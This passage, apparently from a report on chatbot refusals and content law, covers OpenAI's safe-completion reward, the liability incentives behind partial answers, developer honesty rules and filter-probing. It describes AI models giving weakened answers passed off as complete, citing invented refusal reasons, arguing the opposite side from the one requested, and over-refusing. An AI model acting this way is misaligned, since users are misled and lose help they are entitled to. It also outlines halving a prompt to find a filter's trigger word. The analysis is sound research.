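Anthropic's acceptance rate rose by 37 points in about eighteen months with no relevant change in the law. A researcher who only compared chatbots before and after a new statute could therefore easily mistake a change of company policy for an effect of the statute. Showing that the statute made chatbots more cautious requires a comparison group, such as the same companies' models in a country where the law stayed the same.

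Some models accept a request but argue the opposite side. In another chapter for The Future of Free Speech (2025), Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University generated questions on 19 issues from news headlines and asked models for posts on both sides. No model refused, but when asked for a post answering "no", GPT and DeepSeek wrote one answering "yes" 22% of the time. When asked for a "yes" post, GPT answered "no" 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%. A benchmark that only checked for phrases like "I can't help" would have missed these reversals and given both models a perfect score.

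### Rewarding a safe answer

Developers traditionally trained models to decide whether a request was harmful, then answer fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the weakness of this method in OpenAI's model o3. The model gave full technical details when asked, in neutral language, how to ignite a firework compound from a distance, but refused outright when asked for the same details in slightly more suspicious words.

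The alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the request. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives. It then lets the model practise and scores each reply:

r = h × s

The helpfulness score h and the safety score s both run from 0 to 1. A severe violation of OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score of 0, and a borderline one gets something in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a good alternative or a clear explanation of why the model is refusing. With invented scores, the replies to a risky chemistry question might compare as follows:

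| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| General overview without the details | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Under yes-or-no training, the bare refusal would have earned full marks if the developer had labelled the request harmful. Here it earns almost nothing.

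Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. One pair differed only in safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differed in many other ways too. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, and another model graded the answers. In the controlled pair, the new training made answers safer when the user's purpose was unclear and left safety about the same otherwise. Helpfulness rose only slightly for harmless requests but by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones.

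People who compared the controlled pair's answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour reached similar verdicts. They judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the other's in 30%, and the rest were ties. When the new model failed, its answers were usually less harmful. In a test on dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

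This is good evidence that safe completion works better than a bare refusal, at least on OpenAI's own prompts. It is weaker evidence about over-refusal, because much of the gain came from malicious requests, where the grading scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and rewards safety advice or alternatives. In the controlled pair, the new model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity, though the additional failures were probably mild. A firework professional would have got less help from GPT-5 than from o3, because GPT-5 withheld the figures and suggested consulting the manufacturer's data.

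### Partial answers under a strict law

The reward tolerates some risk by design. Suppose a full answer would score 0.9 for helpfulness but has a one in five chance of containing a severe violation. Its expected reward is 0.72, more than the 0.6 for the safe overview, and it stays higher until the chance of a violation reaches one in three. This is because the worst possible reward is zero, hardly lower than the reward for a bare refusal, whereas a provider facing a fine of 250,000 euros can lose far more than it would ever gain from the answer. OpenAI could add a large negative reward for violations, but a large enough one would again make a bare refusal safer than a partial answer.

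Partial answers help a provider most when liability depends on harm or care. If a court awards damages according to the injury, a vague answer that does little harm costs little, and under a fault rule the training itself is evidence of care. Partial answers help much less if the provider pays the same for every violation. Suppose an overview has 20 sentences, each with a one in a million chance of being unlawful, so the whole answer has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a violation. The hypothetical provider that earns one cent per answer would give it if a violation cost 100 euros, but not if a violation cost 250,000.

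*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a design closer to what such a provider needs. It leaves the decision to refuse unchanged and steers the model towards explaining the refusal and offering constructive alternatives. Some risk remains because the model still writes the explanation, and only a fixed reply would remove it. A fixed reply can also offer alternatives, as Gemini's did when it sent voters to Google's search engine.

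### Five ways of withholding an answer

How much help users lose is a separate matter from whether the chatbot misleads them. Suppose someone asks for all the court rulings against a company. There are five, and the provider doesn't want its chatbot to discuss them.

| Reply | What the user receives | What the user may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | A statement that the service can't list rulings about this company | Nothing in particular |
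| Invented reason | A statement that the service never discusses any company | That it treats all companies alike |
| Deflection | A paragraph on how courts publish their rulings | That the chatbot knows nothing more specific |
| Weakened answer | Two of the five rulings, presented as a full list | That there were only two |
| False answer | A statement that there were no rulings | That the company has a clean record |

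The open refusal is the least helpful of these in the narrow sense, since even the weakened answer contains two real rulings. It is still the best for most users because it leaves them with no false belief. The invented reason hides the special treatment, as when Claude Sonnet 4 cited a supposed rule against criticising any political figure.

A deliberately weakened answer is probably the hardest to detect. Everything in it is true, so checking each ruling turns up no errors, while a single newspaper article can expose the false answer. Most refusal benchmarks count both as successful answers. A company under pressure from both a strict law and over-refusal scores could therefore satisfy both with bland, incomplete answers, which would lower its measured refusal rate without giving users any more help.

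Safe completion can produce honest or dishonest partial answers. GPT-5's reply about fireworks was honest because it said which details it was withholding. The reward encourages this by counting a transparent refusal as helpful. But the graders in training see only the prompt and the final reply, so they can reward a good-sounding reason for refusing without knowing whether it is the real one.

### What developers' rules require

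By default, OpenAI forbids its models to mislead users, whether by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change users' understanding. It ranks a good answer first, then a refusal, then a lie of omission, and an outright lie last. In one example, a model asked about Tiananmen Square breaks the rules if it says the subject is beyond its scope, or if it describes the square's history and monuments without mentioning 1989. The weakened answer about court rulings would also break the rules.

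These rules make honesty a default that companies building products on OpenAI's models can override. In one example, a developer tells the model to hide which system it runs on, and the approved response is for the chatbot to pretend not to know. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness. Whoever gives the instruction therefore knows about the change, but the user may not. Under the rules, revealing confidential information is also worse than lying. OpenAI expects this ranking to matter very rarely and applies it only to instructions explicitly marked as confidential, but a company could easily mark a list of legally restricted topics that way.

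For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI also promises to be transparent when it significantly changes a model's behaviour, including "due to local laws", especially where human rights are at stake. The promise doesn't require the model to name the law each time it refuses. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section to the rules titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should think and behave, is stricter about weakened answers. It says Claude is being dishonest if it gives a watered-down result while presenting it as its best effort. Claude must make clear when it is declining, but it doesn't always have to say why. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict the subjects it covers, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. Businesses can't switch this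 requirement off, so it protects users better than a default they could change, though it doesn't entitle users to learn that a law was involved.

Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's rules. Both models are now old, but OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that its models still didn't fully follow the Model Spec.

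### Whether a chatbot can give the legal reason

Naming the law behind a refusal may sometimes be unlawful. Some surveillance laws already forbid companies from revealing the orders they receive, and a government could impose the same secrecy on orders about content. Explaining a German injunction in detail might repeat the accusation that the court banned. In China, an official might decide that a chatbot harms the nation's image by telling users that the law prevents it from discussing a massacre.

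This objection is a good reason not to mention the law, but not a good reason to pretend to answer. The chatbot can say "I can't help with this part, and other sources may have more" without revealing a court order or repeating an accusation. Where the law allows it to say more, it can name the general kind of restriction, such as a court order about statements on this company.

Companies may also worry that honest refusals help people get around a filter. OpenAI points out that if a model refuses only when a user guesses a secret phrase correctly, the user can reconstruct the whole phrase by guessing one word at a time. Keyword filters have a similar weakness. If a single word in a 64-word prompt triggers a block, a user can find it in six attempts by repeatedly testing half of the remaining words.

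But that search works whether or not the chatbot gives a reason, because the user only needs to notice a refusal or a recognisable deflection. To hide the boundary, the provider would have to refuse similar harmless prompts as well. OpenAI's rules allow this in one case, where the model declines to say whether its secret instructions contain a certain word and would decline even if they didn't. This does users little harm when the secret is a banned word, but hiding the edges of a list of forbidden political topics means refusing lawful questions on every neighbouring topic.
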